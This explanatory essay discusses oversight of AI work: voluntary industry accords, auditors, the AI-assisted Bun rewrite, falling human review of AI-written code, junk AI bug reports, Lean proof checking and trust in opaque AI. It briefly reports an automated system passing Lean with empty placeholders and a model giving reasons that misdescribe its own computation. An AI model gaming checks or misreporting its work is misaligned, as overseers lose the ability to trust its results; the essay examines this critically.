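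Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that disagrees with its auditor could leave without breaking any law. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

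### Independence and access

The case for outside specialists is that a company's goals for its product can make it hard for employees to object to harmful changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. An employee who thinks a popular update is harmful has to argue against the goal their colleagues are trying to meet. Outside specialists can lose access or funding, but they usually don't have a career at the company to lose.

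Outsiders aren't always independent, as Epoch AI's funding shows, and insiders can be candid. OpenAI published two audits that cast doubt on its own scores, and the second contradicted the company's own advice. OpenAI may also have had something to gain from the first audit, since The Decoder suggested that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. Readers can assess that audit without knowing OpenAI's motive, because it included specific examples that anyone with the public tasks could check.

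Specialists inside a company are well placed to check its systems because they can see a fault earlier and act on it. OpenAI's staff could try many candidate versions before release, read GPT-5.2's reasoning, and replace the April update in about a day once they had decided to. Outside specialists would need a copy of the model and permission to use it, and may have to wait for both. Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. Users' conversations are private, a competitor or attacker could misuse stolen weights, and a secret test loses its value once a model has trained on it.

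Having the right reviewers may not be enough. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, argues that the worst failures of AI systems weaken the means of correcting them. It warns that human review can come to exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. OpenAI's testers had some evidence in April 2025, but when it conflicted with the A/B test results, they didn't have the authority to stop the release.

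Embedded evaluators come closest of the five arrangements to combining an outsider's independence with an insider's access. The Commission's independent experts could have both by legal right, but only during an investigation. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company every day, but at the invitation of the company they are judging, and they might come to share their new colleagues' views. Their value therefore depends heavily on who pays them and what they may publish. People inside OpenAI already suspected that something was wrong with the April update, so an embedded evaluator who could neither delay it nor warn the public would have made little difference.

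## Whether AI systems can do the specialists' work

Few people are trained to examine the inner workings of complex systems, and AI systems now do some of these specialists' work. The AI systems rewrite software that other programs depend on, search it for flaws and prove theorems. Someone still has to check whether the work is correct, and specialists have usually done that too.

### Half a million lines in a new language

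Bun is a program that runs other programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its users don't need to know what language Bun itself is written in. Until 2026 Bun was written in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun also had to work with a garbage collector, which manages memory automatically, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of worrying about the crashes caused by mixing the two. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code that could misuse memory in this way.

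Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun to Rust, largely with a pre-release version of the AI model Claude Fable 5. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The old version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. It also explains that such projects tend to overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the old version, so a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take eighteen.

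Sumner finished the rewrite in less than two months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Sumner had been promising his article since 9 May, two months before it appeared, which was much longer than the rewrite took. Willison also singled out Sumner's use of trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find fault with the work.

Rewriting an existing program suits AI systems unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Anyone can run both on the same input and compare the results. Sumner reported that Claude Code had used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June and started 10 percent faster on Linux, but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any official release, which convinced him that Claude Code was using the Rust version.

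He was checking which version Anthropic had shipped, not whether it worked correctly. Several weeks without complaints is good evidence that the new version of Bun doesn't crash often, but much weaker evidence that it never gives wrong results. Users can miss rare errors, as users of the Pentium and of brain-imaging software did.

### More code than people can review

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of that code a person read before it was merged.

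Programmers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output. AI came to write about 90 percent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

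Suppose the company used to handle 100 pull requests a week, of which people reviewed 89. The other 11 went through without human review. At the new rates it would handle 310, of which people would review about 211, leaving 99 unreviewed. People would review more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many would go through without human review.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken care. They left about 9 percent more comments on these changes than on others, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. Developers merged them at the same rate as other changes. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they are little evidence about the changes that no person read, and a merged change can still contain a fault.

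One company under orders to double its output may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

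The rate of review by other people was lowest among "fleet operators", contributors who run many AI agents at once, and fell below 30 percent. In early 2024, before such tools were in use, other people reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes. AI therefore can't explain the whole difference between fleet operators and other contributors, though it may explain the fall since then. The analysis counts only AI use that left a trace, and a formal review may be just a click on "approve".

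*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises other research with similar results. In one study, many AI-written pull requests got no review, and AI agents did much of the review on the rest. People often steered the agent instead of judging its code independently. Another study, of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The company with the 802 developers saw more comments but no more rounds, so the extra work for reviewers seems to vary from place to place.

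AI review may well catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, but it adds less when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. If both are versions of the same model, they may misunderstand a task in the same way, and the review is then worth little more than the opinion of Goldman's mechanic who repeats what the first mechanic said. The commenter on Hochstein's post about whether anyone knows the whole system worried about this kind of case, where no person has understood even the part under review.

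### Real flaws and invented ones

AI systems also look for faults in code that people wrote. Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI lets novices produce work at an expert's level. It also lets them produce work that only looks like an expert's, and maintainers of open-source software have received both.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that is built into most phones and operating systems. In July 2025 he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI-generated rubbish, and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a genuine weakness. Three or four of the team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. At that rate the team did 30 to 240 hours of combined work for every genuine weakness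 reported. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, to remove the incentive for sending worthless ones.

Yet in the autumn of 2025 Stenberg had praised a long list of possible faults in curl that Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, found with AI tools. The list led to about fifty corrections. Both the useful and the useless reports came from AI, and someone who knew curl had to read them to tell which were which.

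A bug report is much easier to deal with if it includes an input that crashes the program, because the maintainer can run it and see. If the report only argues that a crash is possible, the maintainer has to follow the argument step by step. Mathematicians now face the same difference with proofs.

### What a checked proof proves

People can accept some results without knowing how anyone got them. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Few results are that easy to check, but mathematicians can give a proof a similar test by writing it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean.

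Lean requires the definitions, statement and proof to be written in its formal language. A fairly small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and even if the proof is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. An ordinary written proof leaves out steps that the author expects readers to supply, so readers have to judge whether each gap can be filled. An AI system that writes fluently can make a gap that can't be filled look like the others.

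On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without them could contain errors. Specialists need time to check those results.

In May OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that it would eventually stay below *n* raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as *n*¹·⁰¹. The model constructed arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds *n* raised to some fixed exponent above 1. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that on the same day nine mathematicians published a paper in which they verified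 the argument and rewrote it for human readers. If the same nine took a week over each of the 722 manuscripts, they would need almost fourteen years. Many manuscripts presumably need less work, and those with Lean proofs should need much less.

Lean proofs need some human checking too. Park describes two attempts to put the Erdős disproof into Lean. In the first, an automated system found that Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory and filled the gap with placeholders. Lean accepted them because they were consistent with its rules, but they proved nothing. Similarly, if somebody defined a "safe bridge" as any bridge at all, Lean would confirm that every bridge is safe.

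The second attempt succeeded, but it assumed two deep theorems without proving them. Lean checked that Erdős was wrong if both theorems hold. Mathematicians already accept them, so the result is respectable, but it still relies on trust in the older literature. A user who saw only that the proof had passed might not know that.

A statement can also mean something different from what its readers suppose. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n* is therefore a theorem in Lean, although most people would expect −1. Lean would also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Neither result is an error in Lean. A specialist has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to check whether they express the intended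 claim.

Checking the statement and definitions of a computer-verified theorem takes much less work than reading the proof, at least when the definitions are familiar. Someone could accept a thousand-page proof after reading only the page that contains the statement and definitions. In newer areas of mathematics, though, one definition may depend on dozens of others, and an AI system may have written those as well.

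Park, who is arguing for more public money for mathematics, concludes that formal checking "does not replace human mathematical capacity; it consumes it." AI systems may well take over much of the work of building Lean's libraries, but the first attempt on the Erdős disproof shows what can go wrong when they do this work unsupervised.

Even a proof that is certainly correct may be of little use to people who don't understand it. The nine mathematicians had to simplify and improve the model's argument before others could build on it. Park's other example is a small neural network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers found that it added by turning numbers into rotations, and they could recognise the method only because they already knew the mathematics. A researcher needs such understanding to use an idea elsewhere, but an engineer who only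 needs to know whether a formula is true can do without it.

### Who answers for an opaque tool

A specialist can inspect a Lean proof or a piece of code, even if the model that produced it is opaque. But many AI systems give only an answer, such as "this growth is malignant". In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, the philosopher Koskinen (2023) argues that relying on such answers breaks an arrangement that science depends on.

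She starts from Hardwig's observation that scientists have to take much of their colleagues' work on trust. She holds that this trust requires more than expecting colleagues to be accurate. They must also be able to answer for careless or dishonest work, and other people must check on them, for example through peer review. Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but on the usual view this is acceptable because someone else understands each instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.

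Koskinen argues that this no longer works when a system is opaque to everyone in Humphreys's stronger sense, because nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it. She calls reliance on such a system blind. In one of her examples, researchers designed a small colourful patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. A scientist would notice if a classifier took a seagull for a toaster, but might miss an equally bad mistake that looked more plausible.

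Perhaps a scientist and an AI system could count as one agent, with the scientist answerable for both. The philosophers Palermos and Pritchard accept this for a person and an instrument if the person can notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen thinks a scientist using an opaque classifier can't. Andy Clark doesn't require monitoring, since nobody monitors their own memory either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter about memory than everyday life is. Historians don't accept a recollection as evidence just because the witness is sincere. A scientist may get an idea by an obscure mental process, but has to justify it publicly without relying on that process, and an opaque system may leave no way to do this.

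Koskinen limits her conclusion by agreeing with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when AI only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it by other means. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean fits this description, as does code that a programmer reads and understands before merging it. If the programmer merges the code unread, nobody has the understanding that Koskinen's view requires, even though the programmer could have read it.

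Others think she asks for too much understanding. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) replies that developers can be responsible for what their opaque systems do, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in empirical science done entirely by people. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 its developers entered it in a competition to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. After that, biologists had good reason to rely on it, although nobody could explain each prediction.

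The counterexample is convincing for proteins like those in the test. It is close to computational reliabilism, and it still depends on accountable people, since biologists have to trust whoever ran the competition. Koskinen holds that science needs specialists who understand the tool or can justify its results independently, while the opposing view is that it needs specialists who can test the tool properly. For AlphaFold2, the specialists needed for testing include the people who measure proteins in laboratories. If laboratories stopped measuring because the predictions were so good, nobody would have new measurements to test the next version against.

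### Whether AI resembles an expert

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Éloïse Boisseau rejects the argument that patients could rely on an accurate AI system just as they rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she particularly disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also criticised the habit of presenting AI systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses".

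A patient can ask a doctor why she recommends an operation, another doctor can question her answer, and she can lose her licence for malpractice. A language model will also give reasons, but they may not describe what it did, as when Claude claimed to have carried the one when adding two numbers.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of *epistemic authority*, not that it is an expert. Having epistemic authority means, roughly, that a source's word can carry special weight because the source is in a better position to know. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that one thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that AI has features of both and that scientists rely on it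 for a new kind of reason. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise.

Part of this disagreement is about what "authority" means. Some AI systems have it on some questions if it requires only a better record than the user's, but not if it requires somebody who can give reasons and answer for mistakes. The two views also differ in practice. If Boisseau is right, a patient can't simply transfer her trust from the doctor to the program, because she still needs a doctor who can judge the program's answer. If Majszak and Sartori are right, she might sometimes reasonably rely on the program's answer directly, though somebody would still have to establish that this trust was justified, and for which questions.

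Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, asks where the reasoning takes place. The makers of a traditional thermometer decide in advance how the height of the mercury relates to temperature and check this against known temperatures. An AI system that estimates something from an image learns the relation from examples, so what it measures depends partly on which examples it saw. The people who train medical systems are often computer scientists, and the doctors who use them may not know what was in the training data or when the system fails. Žliobaitė notes that users then tend to rely on a developer's reputation or published scores. In her account, keeping both doctors and computer scientists is not enough if nobody understands both the training and the medicine.

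### When to defer

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that reads about 95 percent of chest X-rays correctly and a doctor who reads about 80 percent correctly. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) compares two ways the doctor could treat the AI's answer. Under *preemptionism*, it replaces her own reasons. Under the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers, she weighs it alongside her other reasons, though it is often a very strong one.

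The case for replacing a doctor's judgment with an AI's is that the hospital would read more X-rays correctly. Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of X-rays and the doctor on 80 percent, they make mistakes independently, and the only answers are yes and no. Out of every 100 X-rays, they would disagree on 23, with the AI right on 19 of those and the doctor on 4. If the doctor always defers to the AI, the hospital gets 95 percent right. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, it gets 87.5 percent right.

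But if she could tell which four she was right about, the hospital would get 99 percent. Lange therefore wants her to defer except in four kinds of case.

| When to hold back | Example for the X-ray system |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area where the AI has been tested | The patient is a child, and the tests covered only adults |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The system often misses fractures on pictures from one machine |
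| An equally reliable person or AI disagrees | A second system with as good a record gives the opposite answer |
| The user has relevant evidence that the AI probably didn't consider | The doctor knows that the patient has had part of a lung removed |

Lange thinks the usual objections to deferring completely are stronger for AI than for people. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, and its answers show no hesitation or doubt when a question is beyond its abilities. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer may also end up with no reasons at all.

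When none of the four exceptions applies, however, Lange's doctor defers, so the two policies give the same result for most X-rays. But preemptionism requires the doctor to know only that the AI is better than she is, while Lange's view requires her to know what the developers tested and what the AI may have overlooked, and to be able to form her own opinion. Lange believes few current systems deserve default deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

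Lange also expects this role to keep experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. The figures on code review give some reason to doubt this. The company with the 802 developers still had people whose job included reading changes, but as the number of changes grew, it let more of them through unread. A hospital could do the same with X-rays. If it wants the extra 4 percent, it has to give the doctor enough time to look at each X-ray, and enough X-rays to read without seeing the AI's answer.
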